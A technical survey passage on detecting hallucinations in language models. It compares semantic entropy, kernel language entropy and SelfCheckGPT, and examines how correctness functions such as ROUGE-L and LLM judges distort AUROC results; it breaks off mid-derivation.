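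In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues changed how they estimate the entropy. The 2023 formula averaged −ln P(c) over the groups, which gives every group equal weight. The new one weights each group by its probability, and they say it works much better. In the Paris example with a 0.9 group and a 0.1 group, equal weights would give 1.20 nats instead of 0.33. They also fixed tokenizer-related bugs that had made the 2023 results much worse, so the older figures probably understate how well the method works.

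The two papers also differ in sampling temperature. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC at 0.5, because higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling.

### Results on 30 combinations of model and dataset

For the 2024 experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used five datasets:

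- TriviaQA (trivia)
- SQuAD (general knowledge)
- BioASQ (life sciences)
- NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google)
- SVAMP (elementary maths problems)

The researchers tested three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two sizes of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct on 400 questions from each dataset. The models had to answer in one brief sentence. The researchers withheld the source passages that some datasets include because the models made too few mistakes with them.

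These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations:

| Method | AUROC | Labelled examples used by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | None |
| P(True) | 0.698 | Up to 20, in the prompt |
| Naive sequence entropy | 0.691 | None |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 | A training set |

In P(True), the model evaluates its own answer. The prompt includes the graded examples and the sampled answers, and presents one of the sampled answers as the proposed answer for the model to label true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to "true".

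Embedding regression is a detector trained to predict whether the model's answer will be right. It fits a logistic regression to the model's final hidden state, a list of numbers the model computes while processing the text. When the researchers trained it on one of the other four datasets instead of the one it was tested on, it performed worse. That is a problem for new tasks, which may lack labelled examples from the right distribution. Semantic entropy has no training set, so it avoids this mismatch, though its accuracy could still vary from task to task.

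The researchers also measured how much accuracy would improve if a system refused to answer the questions it was most uncertain about. They calculated the accuracy on the remaining questions at every cut-off and took the area under the curve. Semantic entropy scored best on this measure too.

Farquhar and colleagues describe these results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the tests count every wrong answer, including errors that the model repeats in every sample, which have an entropy near zero. Embedding regression can learn to detect other kinds of errors but still did worse, so they conclude that confabulations are one of the main kinds of error.

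That conclusion is less well supported than the result, because a logistic regression on one hidden state may just be a poor detector. Kang and colleagues found that SAPLMA, a trained classifier, did better than semantic entropy on trivia questions.

Semantic entropy's lead over P(True) is also uncertain. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used the same five datasets, and two of its authors had worked on the earlier experiments. With LLaMA 2 70B Chat, P(True) beat semantic entropy on four of the five datasets and averaged 0.77 against 0.70. With Falcon 40B, the averages were almost equal, at 0.74 for P(True) and 0.75 for semantic entropy.

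The two teams used different models for grouping and marking, which may be part of the explanation. Nikitin and colleagues grouped answers with DeBERTa and marked them with Llama 3 8B, while Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for grouping and GPT-4 for marking. The published figures don't show how much either difference mattered, but both can affect the AUROC even if the model under test stays the same.

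### What semantic entropy needs besides the model

Semantic entropy can be computed without labelled examples of right and wrong answers, but it requires an entailment model. DeBERTa, one such model, learned to predict entailment from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other, not whether either is true. GPT-3.5 can also predict entailment with a suitable prompt. In both cases, the method relies on knowledge of language from outside the model under test.

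Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as the entailment model for the short questions partly because it agreed well with human raters and partly because it led to good confabulation detection. Measuring detection requires knowing which answers were wrong, so labels had some influence on the design. For the biographies, they chose DeBERTa based on its AUROC on training data. Making these choices is much less demanding than training a detector, but someone applying the method to a very different task might have to make them again.

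The tests also required reference answers, which GPT-4 used to mark the model's answers. The researchers checked its judgements against human ones.

### False claims in biographies

A paragraph contains many claims, so resampling it doesn't produce a simple set of competing answers. A model might write about someone's family in one sample and their career in another without being uncertain about either. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each paragraph into separate claims and turned the claims into questions.

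They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who were well known enough to have a Wikipedia page but did not have much detailed coverage. GPT-4 then split the text into 150 claims, and the researchers checked them by hand and found 45 false. For each claim, the procedure was:

1. A language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
2. GPT-4 gives three new short answers to each question.
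3. A program adds the original claim to each set of three and calculates the discrete semantic entropy of the four answers.
4. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

When more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers set the entropy to its maximum. This rule treats a refusal as evidence of uncertainty. A plain count of meanings would miss that uncertainty if every answer was "unknown", because the answers would all share one meaning.

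Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both a version of P(True) and a simpler method that asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) improved accuracy slightly more once a system rejected more than 20% of the claims. The researchers say that badly targeted questions caused most of the procedure's errors.

This test is small, with only 45 false claims, and claims from the same biography may be right or wrong together. It still shows that the method can work on a paragraph, as long as another model can turn each claim into good questions.

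### When the grouping goes wrong

LLaMA 2 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of its sampled answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. The reference answer was 1998, and the model's main answer was 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the program put them in separate groups. Semantic entropy wrongly predicted a confabulation. Naive entropy did not, because the sentences were almost identical.

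Farquhar and colleagues list three of the sampled answers, one with just the year and two with the full date. If the year alone counts as a different meaning from the full date, those three would give an entropy of 0.64 nats. The right grouping depends on what the question is for. Someone who only wants the year has been given the same answer each time, but the difference might matter to someone filling in a form that asks for a day and month.

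The program can also group answers that should be separate. For example, Farquhar and colleagues found that it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about what encephalitis inflames. They recommend checking real examples before using the method in a product.

For the biographies, they used a looser rule that grouped two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in one group. But it can also make the result depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". If "1998" comes first, both dates match it, so all three form one group and the entropy is zero. If the two full dates come first, they contradict each other and start separate groups. The year then joins one of them, and the entropy is 0.64 nats.

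Long solutions to maths problems are harder still to group by meaning. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) notes that the semantic entropy tests used only elementary maths problems. In more advanced problems, two solutions can share most of their steps but end with different answers, or use different steps to reach the same answer. Someone has to decide whether to group them by their reasoning or by their final answer.

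### Measuring how similar the answers are

Instead of deciding whether two answers mean exactly the same thing, a program can measure how similar they are. Nikitin and colleagues do this with a method called kernel language entropy. The program puts the similarities between all the answers in a table, or matrix, and scales it so that the diagonal adds up to 1. It then calculates

−Σ λ ln λ

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the matrix, a set of numbers that summarize its structure. This is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics.

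For two answers with a similarity of s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 nats if the answers have nothing in common (s = 0), the same as for two equal groups. It falls to 0.33 nats at a similarity of 0.8 and to zero if the answers are identical in meaning (s = 1). A date and a year could therefore count as slightly different answers instead of completely different ones.

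To find the similarities, Nikitin and colleagues run an entailment model on every pair of answers in both directions. They count entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0, then add the scores for the two directions. The date and the year would get 1.5 out of a possible 2. A further step turns these scores into the matrix. They also prove that the right choice of matrix gives exactly the same result as semantic entropy, so their method generalizes it.

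They tested it on 60 combinations of model and dataset, and their best version beat the earlier methods in most head-to-head comparisons. It averaged an AUROC of 0.79 on both LLaMA 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B, compared with 0.70 and 0.75 for semantic entropy. But on NQ-Open with Falcon, it scored 0.76 and semantic entropy scored 0.78, a difference within the margin of error.

The method has settings that control how the similarities spread between answers. The researchers tried choosing them with 100 labelled examples per dataset and from plots that don't require labels. Both approaches gave similar results, so this improvement doesn't seem to depend on having more reference data.

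Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, also object to strict grouping, because it is sensitive to the order of the answers and to errors by the entailment model. They let an answer belong partly to several groups. They combine entailment with a similarity measure based on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then use Rényi entropy, a family of formulas with a setting for how much weight rare meanings get. They report more stable results with few samples, but their method has more settings to choose.

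### Checking one sentence at a time

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) also compares sampled answers, but it scores each sentence in a particular response. Manakul, Liusie and Gales had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. They labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand and found that 73% were at least partly false.

For each passage, they sampled 20 more at temperature 1 and checked whether these supported each sentence in the original. They tried five ways of doing this:

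- measuring the similarity between sentences
- turning the sentence into multiple-choice questions and answering them from the samples
- counting how often its words appeared in the samples
- using an entailment model to look for contradictions
- asking a language model whether each sample supported the sentence

The table below compares some of these with measures based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. The first column gives the area under the precision–recall curve for finding false sentences, on which random guessing scores 73.0. The second gives the correlation with human ratings of whole passages.

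| Method | False sentences | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 80.7 | 0.56 |
| Least probable token | 87.5 | 0.58 |
| Rarest word in the samples | 85.6 | 0.65 |
| Entailment model | 92.5 | 0.74 |
| Language model prompt | 93.4 | 0.78 |

The comparison puts token entropy at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers could see GPT-3's probabilities for only the top five tokens at each position. When they used LLaMA instead to get full distributions, the correlation for average entropy fell to 0.34. This supports the earlier point that another model's uncertainty can be a poor guide.

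Manakul and colleagues also tested the detector with a source of facts, replacing the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article. The prompt method's passage correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Performance improved most on a harder task, finding entirely false sentences in passages that weren't false throughout, where the area under the curve rose from 53.2 to 65.3. Agreement between samples was a useful substitute for reference text, but it worked less well.

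### The cost of repeated sampling

All of these methods take more computing than generating a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much, including the comparisons between answers, and say that about five samples are usually enough. The kernel method of Nikitin and colleagues compares every pair of answers in both directions, which means 90 entailment checks for ten answers. The matrix calculation adds almost no further computing.

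Checking longer text takes more computation. The biography method generates 18 new answers for each claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims, in addition to the questions. SelfCheckGPT's prompt method takes about 160 prompts for an average passage of eight sentences with 20 samples. Manakul and colleagues found that reducing the number of samples from 20 to four lowered the passage correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76, and they suggest the entailment version as an option that needs less computation. Semantic entropy probes avoid repeated sampling by predicting the entropy from the model's internal states, but they must first be trained.

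## How do reference answers decide which responses count as wrong?

Most researchers use an automatic correctness function to mark a model's responses against the reference answers, and the choice of function can change the marks a great deal. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had the model Mistral 7B answer 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. A popular word-overlap rule marked 7.8% of the answers right, while a language model acting as a judge marked 39.0% of the same answers right. The two methods therefore disagreed on at least 31% of the answers, and a detector that finds the errors marked by one method well could do badly on those marked by the other.

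Researchers seldom check these marks by hand. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that only six used human labels. The other 61 automated the marking, and only 14 of those compared the automatic marks with human ones. The most common automatic methods were LLM judges, used in 26 papers, and word overlap, used in 19.

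### Counting shared words

Token F1 counts the words that a response shares with the reference. It combines precision, which here means the share of the response's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the response. The formula simplifies to

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the response + words in the reference)

Janiak and colleagues give an example in which the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference answer is "1813". The response, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813.", has 12 words and shares one with the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (12 + 1), or 0.15.

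ROUGE-L uses the same formula but counts only words that appear in the same order in both texts. Suppose the reference is "England beat Scotland" and the response is "Scotland beat England". Token F1 is 1.0 because both contain the same words. The longest sequence they share in the same order is one word, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3), or 0.33.

Both scores need a cut-off to become marks. Kuhn and colleagues counted a response as right if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3, and other teams adopted the rule. It would accept the answer about Scotland. These are the results for three real examples from Janiak and colleagues:

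| Question | Reference | Response | ROUGE-L | Mark | Correct mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | The 12-word sentence above | 0.15 | wrong | right |
| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | wrong | right |
| How many episodes does season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* have? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | right | wrong |

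The first kind of error, failing a response for its length, was the most frequent. With a one-word reference, a correct response of n words scores 2/(n + 1), so only responses of five words or fewer score above 0.3. "It was published in 1813" passes with 0.33, but "The book was published in 1813" fails with 0.29. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 37.5% of the correct answers in its experiments had a ROUGE-L score below 20 out of 100.

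One way to avoid this is to use only the recall half of ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the response and doesn't penalize extra words. The *Pride and Prejudice* sentence then gets a full score, but so would "1811, 1812 or 1813".

### Comparing meanings

Embedding similarity can recognize different words for the same thing. A program turns each text into an embedding, which is a vector of numbers, and compares the two vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but suppose "elevation" were (0.8, 0.6) and "relief" were (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors would have length 1, so their cosine similarity would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. That would pass even a strict cut-off of 0.9, whereas ROUGE-L gives the pair zero.

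A weakness of similarity scoring is that texts about the same thing can score high even when they disagree. For example, "23 episodes" and "24 episodes" would probably get a high similarity score because they differ by only one digit.

An LLM judge receives the question, the reference answer, the response and marking instructions. Janiak and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and included marked examples in the prompt. In one, the question is who plays Iron Man and the reference is "Robert Downey Jr." The response is a full sentence that also mentions Tony Stark and the Marvel films, and it is marked correct. The judge must label each response "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse".

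Other judges give a number, so they again need a cut-off. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) had GPT-3.5 score each response from 0 to 1, and a human check found that the accuracy of these scores was about 0.95. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a judge that rates responses from 0 to 100, where a rating above 70 counts as right. A small share of that judge's replies contain no rating that a program can easily read.

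Judges can also give different marks to the same response on different runs. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out that most earlier studies ignored this, and uses the average of several judge variants as its standard.

### No cut-off works everywhere

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules that several earlier studies used to decide which responses were wrong. Some set the ROUGE-L cut-off at 0.3 and others at 0.5, while the cut-offs for embedding similarity were 0.5 and 0.9. If the reference is "1813" and the ROUGE-L cut-off is 0.5, "In 1813" passes but "It was 1813" does not.

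To find the best cut-offs, they collected 900 answers from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and had a person label each one. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people who labelled the same 300 answers had a kappa of 0.81.

The best ROUGE-L cut-offs were 0.06, 0.07 and 0.03 for the three models, all less than a quarter of the usual 0.3. Even with these cut-offs, kappa was only 0.40 to 0.48. A cut-off of 0.03 accepts a correct response of up to 65 words when the reference is one word, but it also accepts many wrong responses that share a word with a longer reference. Across the three models, the best cut-offs missed 197 of the 401 hallucinated answers. These figures make ROUGE-L look better than it is, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same answers they tested them on.

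BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, did no better, with a kappa of 0.39 to 0.49. The worst rule was strict entailment, which accepts a response only if the reference implies it. If the reference is only the date "1813", it doesn't imply that Jane Austen wrote anything, so a correct response that says she did would fail. This rule marked 468 of the 499 right answers as wrong.

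Ilia and Aziz rated ROUGE-L more favorably on trivia questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, finding it a medium-quality judge at a cut-off of 0.3 and a good one at 0.1, in the same group as two LLM judges. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, had four people label each of 450 answers and found that the best cut-off depended on the task and on how wordy the model was. A cut-off tuned for one model may therefore be wrong for another, and finding a good one takes human labels.

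The cut-off also affects how good a detector looks. *Semantic Density* (2024) varied the ROUGE-L cut-off from 0.1 to 1.0. As the marking got stricter, the AUROC generally rose for the method the paper proposes and fell for most other methods.

### Checking ROUGE-L against people

Janiak and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three question sets: NQ-Open (the Google questions), TriviaQA and SQuAD. As in the original semantic entropy experiments, they sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 to compute the scores, then generated one more at temperature 0.1 and marked it. They ran everything twice, once with only the question and an instruction to be brief, and once with five example questions and their short answers in the prompt.

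For their human study, they had three people label each of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions. The annotators were unpaid friends and acquaintances who agreed well with each other (kappa 0.80). The table below compares the two automatic rules with the human labels. The counts follow from the published precision, recall and agreement, if agreement means Cohen's kappa.

| | Marked wrong | Really wrong | Wrong answers missed | Precision | Agreement |
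|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 67 | 3 | 0.401 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 91 | 67 | 3 | 0.736 | 0.723 |

Both rules caught 95.7% of the wrong answers, but ROUGE-L also marked 100 of the 130 right answers as wrong. (The researchers write in one passage that ROUGE-L has high precision and misses many hallucinations, but their table and abstract show the opposite.) About a quarter of the answers the LLM judge marked as wrong were actually right.

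These figures exaggerate how often ROUGE-L goes wrong in normal use, because the researchers chose a sample with many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, to study ROUGE-L's failures. They also tested how well ROUGE-L scores separated the answers the judge marked right from those it marked wrong, using ordinary answers to all three question sets. The AUROC was 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral without examples in the prompt, better than for any of the four other automatic measures they tried, including BERTScore.

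An AUROC doesn't involve a cut-off, though. ROUGE-L can rank answers roughly correctly while a cut-off of 0.3 still marks most of the correct ones wrong, as the gap between 7.8% and 39.0% suggests. Giving Mistral five examples of short answers brought the two figures closer, to 20.9% and 35.8%, probably because its answers became more like the references.

### How the detectors' results changed

Janiak and colleagues then tested the same detectors on both sets of marks. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of an answer were on average. Length-normalized entropy is the naive sequence entropy from the previous section, divided by length. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal states differ between sampled answers, and eRank measures how spread out those states are within an answer. The last row uses only the length of the answer. Each cell shows the AUROC with ROUGE-L marks,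 then with the judge's marks. The prompts contained no examples.

| Detector | Mistral, NQ-Open | Mistral, average | Llama, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 → 0.584 | 0.737 → 0.570 | 0.715 → 0.725 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 → 0.645 | 0.679 → 0.633 | 0.547 → 0.617 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 → 0.729 | 0.782 → 0.712 | 0.751 → 0.760 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 → 0.669 | 0.817 → 0.656 | 0.763 → 0.686 |
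| eRank | 0.925 → 0.678 | 0.765 → 0.611 | 0.765 → 0.638 |
| Answer length | 0.934 → 0.634 | 0.908 → 0.644 | 0.790 → 0.643 |

The answers and the detector scores are the same on both sides of each arrow. Only the marks differ.

The drop of up to 45.9% highlighted in the abstract is the fall in perplexity's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584, with the difference of 0.268 divided by the lower figure. Dividing by the starting figure, as is usual, gives 31%. Both percentages understate the loss, because random scores already have an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity went from 0.352 above chance to 0.084 above it, losing about three quarters of its apparent ability.

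Perplexity's starting AUROC may be misleading. No AUROC in the published tables is below 0.5, even for detectors that seem to do no better than chance, so the researchers may have reversed scores that ranked answers backwards. Perplexity's scores may be among those reversed, because Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.42) and ROUGE-L marks long answers as wrong.

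Semantic entropy's scores fell less than those of most detectors. Its score fell by 0.107 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, but its average for Llama rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760. On Llama's TriviaQA answers it rose from 0.769 to 0.832, so ROUGE-L marks can also make a detector look worse than it is. The large drops occurred mostly with Mistral when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, its answers were often longer than the references despite the instruction to be brief.

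### Answer length as a detector

When ROUGE-L was used to mark answers right or wrong, the length of Mistral's answers predicted errors better than any of the detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.908. This is partly circular, because the ROUGE-L rule marks long answers wrong. Janiak and colleagues report that responses of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct.

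Their repetition experiment tested this directly. They duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which makes an answer longer without changing its content, and measured the AUROC again with ROUGE-L marks:

| Repetitions | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| 1 | 0.935 | 0.894 | 0.901 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 0.909 | 0.907 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.948 | 0.919 |

Repeating an answer can turn a pass into a fail. The five-word answer "It was published in 1813" scores 0.33 and passes. Written twice, it has ten words and scores 2 × 1 / (10 + 1), or 0.18, so it fails. The table doesn't name the detector, which makes the result harder to interpret. The starting figures for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's, but the SQuAD figure doesn't.

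Length remained informative with the judge's marks, though less so. The researchers tried the length of one answer, the average length of the sampled answers, and the spread (standard deviation) of their lengths. These are the average AUROCs over the three question sets:

| | Llama, with examples | Llama, without | Mistral, with examples | Mistral, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.712 |
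| Spread of lengths | 0.751 | 0.675 | 0.610 | 0.530 |
| Average length | 0.721 | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.645 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.643 | 0.693 | 0.644 |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that simple length measures rival or exceed methods such as semantic entropy. On average, however, semantic entropy scored higher for both models, with and without examples in the prompt. The best length measure came within about 0.02 of it when the prompt included examples, but trailed by 0.07 to 0.08 when it did not. Average length narrowly beat semantic entropy on Mistral's SQuAD answers (0.705 against 0.698).

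Still, measuring the spread of answer lengths requires no entailment model, so semantic entropy's lead of 0.02 is small given the extra work. Semantic entropy may also pick up some of the same signal, since its correlation with length was 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral. Eigenscore's correlations were higher, at 0.83 and 0.89.

Length did worse in Santilli and colleagues' study. When they used LLM judges, answer length in tokens and in characters ranked last among the methods compared. The two studies may not conflict much, because Santilli and colleagues tested the length of the answer, not how much length varied across samples. The length of a single answer was also the weakest of the three measures for Llama in the table above. The next section covers their explanation of how a bias shared by a detector and the marking rule distorts AUROC.

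Refusals may account for some of the length effect. Janiak and colleagues counted every refusal as a hallucination, although "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is not a false statement. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 NQ-Open questions and 924 SQuAD questions, more than a quarter of the answers marked wrong on each dataset. A refusal is much longer than a one-word answer, so a model that refuses in some samples and answers in others will produce a wide spread of lengths. But refusals can't explain the whole effect, because the spread of lengths predicted hallucinations best on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.806, where Llama refused only 95 questions.

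Counting refusals as errors can also penalize semantic entropy. If a model refuses in all ten samples, the entropy is close to zero, so the test records a missed hallucination. *CHORD* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its judge first labels each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and the program then groups abstentions with correct answers. The same refusal is therefore an error in one study and a success in the other. (A later section covers proposals to treat expressed uncertainty as a category of its own.)

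### What the judge's instructions count as wrong

Marking also depends on whether a judge fails unsupported statements or only false ones. The reference "1813" doesn't mention Jane Austen, so a judge that requires support for every claim should fail the *Pride and Prejudice* sentence, while a judge that looks for false claims should pass it. Valjakka and colleagues call these standards reference faithfulness and factual correctness. Both standards would fail a sentence that named Charlotte Brontë as the author, even if it gave the right year.

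Their human labels follow the factual standard. They ran seven LLM judges with a prompt for each standard and compared the results with the human labels. The table shows four judges' results on Mistral's 300 answers, of which 147 were right and 153 were hallucinated. Each cell gives the result with the faithfulness prompt, then with the factual prompt.

| Judge | Agreement (kappa) | Right answers failed | Hallucinations missed |
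|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 → 0.62 | 144 → 40 | 0 → 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 → 0.63 | 117 → 32 | 2 → 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 28 → 24 | 18 → 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.28 → 0.22 | 65 → 2 | 43 → 117 |

GPT-5.4 followed the faithfulness prompt so strictly that it marked nearly every correct answer as wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar marks with the faithfulness and factual prompts, so using a more capable judge doesn't guarantee a particular reading of the instructions. Llama 3 8B, the weakest of the four judges, got worse with the factual prompt and missed most of the hallucinations.

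The comparison favours the factual prompt by design, because the human labels used the same standard. It still shows that a prompt can make a judge measure something other than what a study is about. When the researchers removed the extra details from answers and ran the faithfulness prompt again, the judge rejected 23.2% of the right answers, down from 52.9%. The comparison doesn't show that faithfulness is a bad standard, and Valjakka and colleagues say it is often the right one for summaries and for answers based on a supplied document.

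They also tested whether the improvement came from the factual prompt's more detailed structure. Giving the faithfulness prompt the same structure made no detectable difference, and neither did shortening the factual prompt. The improvement came from telling the judge that information missing from the reference is not an error unless it is false or contradicts the reference.

In their view, the instructions for the main semantic entropy experiments concern faithfulness, because GPT-4 had to decide whether a response meant the same as the reference, not whether it was true. The one-sentence answers in those experiments left less room for extra detail.

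### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge needs either a reference answer or its own knowledge of the subject. With a reference, it should only have to compare two texts, which doesn't require knowing the answer, but judges sometimes rely on their own knowledge anyway.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing reference answers with false ones. A judge that follows the reference should then accept a response that matches the false answer and reject one that gives the original answer. They tried 13 judges on four datasets, using either a random answer of the same type or a plausible wrong answer. These are some of the results on SciQ, a set of science questions, as percentages of correct verdicts:

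| Judge | Random swap: original → false reference | Plausible swap: original → false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

Accuracy dropped most when the response matched the false reference, because the judges often rejected the response anyway. To check that the judges could do the task, the researchers picked questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. Accuracy was then nearly the same with both references. The drop therefore came from the conflict between the false reference and what the judge had learned, not from an inability to compare answers. Prompting the judge with examples, more detailed instructions or a request to reason step by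 step did not solve the problem.

Random swaps are an artificial test, since few datasets give the name of an unrelated person as the answer. Plausible swaps are closer to a real mistake or an outdated answer, and GPT-5 handled those almost perfectly. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge in a check of only 50 examples, and warns that stronger models may make the problem worse. That warning is based on how GPT-5.2 answered questions under conflicting information, not on how it judged answers. The GPT-5 results are more direct evidence and more encouraging.

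A judge that overrides the reference answer may mark a response more accurately if the reference is out of date. But researchers then can't tell whether a mark is based on the dataset's answer or the judge's own, and a judge without a correct reference can make the same factual errors as the model it is marking.

### Questions with more than one right answer

The topographic map question asks for "one element", so "rivers", "elevation" and "relief" would all be good answers. Because a single reference can't cover all of these, many datasets store several accepted answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* has the judge compare the response with each one and keeps the highest rating. The judge in *CHORD* receives a list of acceptable answers and, for some questions, a list of known wrong ones.

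Other questions require a list. *MAQA* (2024) marks each item in a response separately, mainly using precision. If a model asked for the three Baltic states names Estonia, Latvia and Finland, two of its three items are right, so precision is 0.67. Recall is also 0.67, because the response leaves out Lithuania. A single right-or-wrong mark couldn't reflect both the two correct countries and the error.

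Ambiguous questions are harder to mark because different readings can have different right answers. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) compared three ways of marking responses to such questions. ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 had F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.82, while ChatGPT as judge scored 0.87 to 0.93. A smaller Mistral judge did better than ROUGE-L in three of four comparisons and worse in the other. ChatGPT did best, but ROUGE-L was much closer to it than in the human study by Janiak and colleagues, whose sample was chosen to include disagreements.

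Right answers can also change over time or differ between regions, as Lee and colleagues point out. The reference answer to a question about who currently holds an office needs a date, and someone has to update it. Open-ended writing usually has no stored answer, so Farquhar and colleagues checked their biography claims by hand.

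## Can faults in the labels change which detector looks best?

Faulty labels can change which detector looks best if the faults depend on something that also affects the detectors' scores. Answer length is the clearest example. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, so a detector that gives long answers high scores gets a higher AUROC by matching ROUGE-L's mistakes. Faults unrelated to the scores pull every AUROC toward 0.5 but leave the detectors in the same order, apart from chance variation.

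Santilli and colleagues make this argument formally and test it on question answering. Researchers almost never know for certain which answers are right, so they calculate AUROC from labels assigned by a correctness function. A published AUROC is therefore an estimate, and its error depends on what kinds of mistakes the correctness function makes.

### Errors unrelated to the score

Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of A. To estimate it, we pair an answer marked right with an answer marked wrong and check whether the second has the higher score. Let a be the chance that an answer marked right really is right, and b the chance that an answer marked wrong really is wrong. (Santilli and colleagues call these the true positive and true negative rates, though those names usually mean the chance that a right answer gets marked right and that a wrong one gets marked wrong.) There are four kinds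 of pair:

| The pair | How common it is | Chance that the answer marked wrong scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both marks are correct | ab | A |
| Both answers are really right | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| Both answers are really wrong | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| Both marks are mistaken | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − A |

The last column holds only if the errors are independent of the score. Among the right answers, those that the function marks wrong must have the same spread of scores as the others, and likewise for the wrong answers. Multiplying the two columns and adding up the rows gives

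measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, the measured AUROC is 70% as far from 0.5 as the true AUROC. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.71, and one with 0.70 would have 0.64, so the better detector still ranks first. The order would reverse only if a + b were less than 1, which would mean the labels were worse than guessing.

Under these conditions, the AUROC estimate is biased in the usual sense, because its expected value in this example is 0.71 instead of 0.80. Santilli and colleagues call AUROC "unbiased" here in their main text, but their appendix describes the estimate as biased toward 0.5. The expected ranking of the detectors stays the same, though chance can reverse it more easily than with perfect labels because the gap is 0.07 instead of 0.10.

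The result also holds outside language models. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses the same straight-line relation for text classifiers trained on corrupted labels. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), a 2015 paper showed that a classifier trained to maximize AUROC has the same optimum whether the labels are corrupted or clean.

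In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) derive a similar formula for a rule that flips each mark with probability p:

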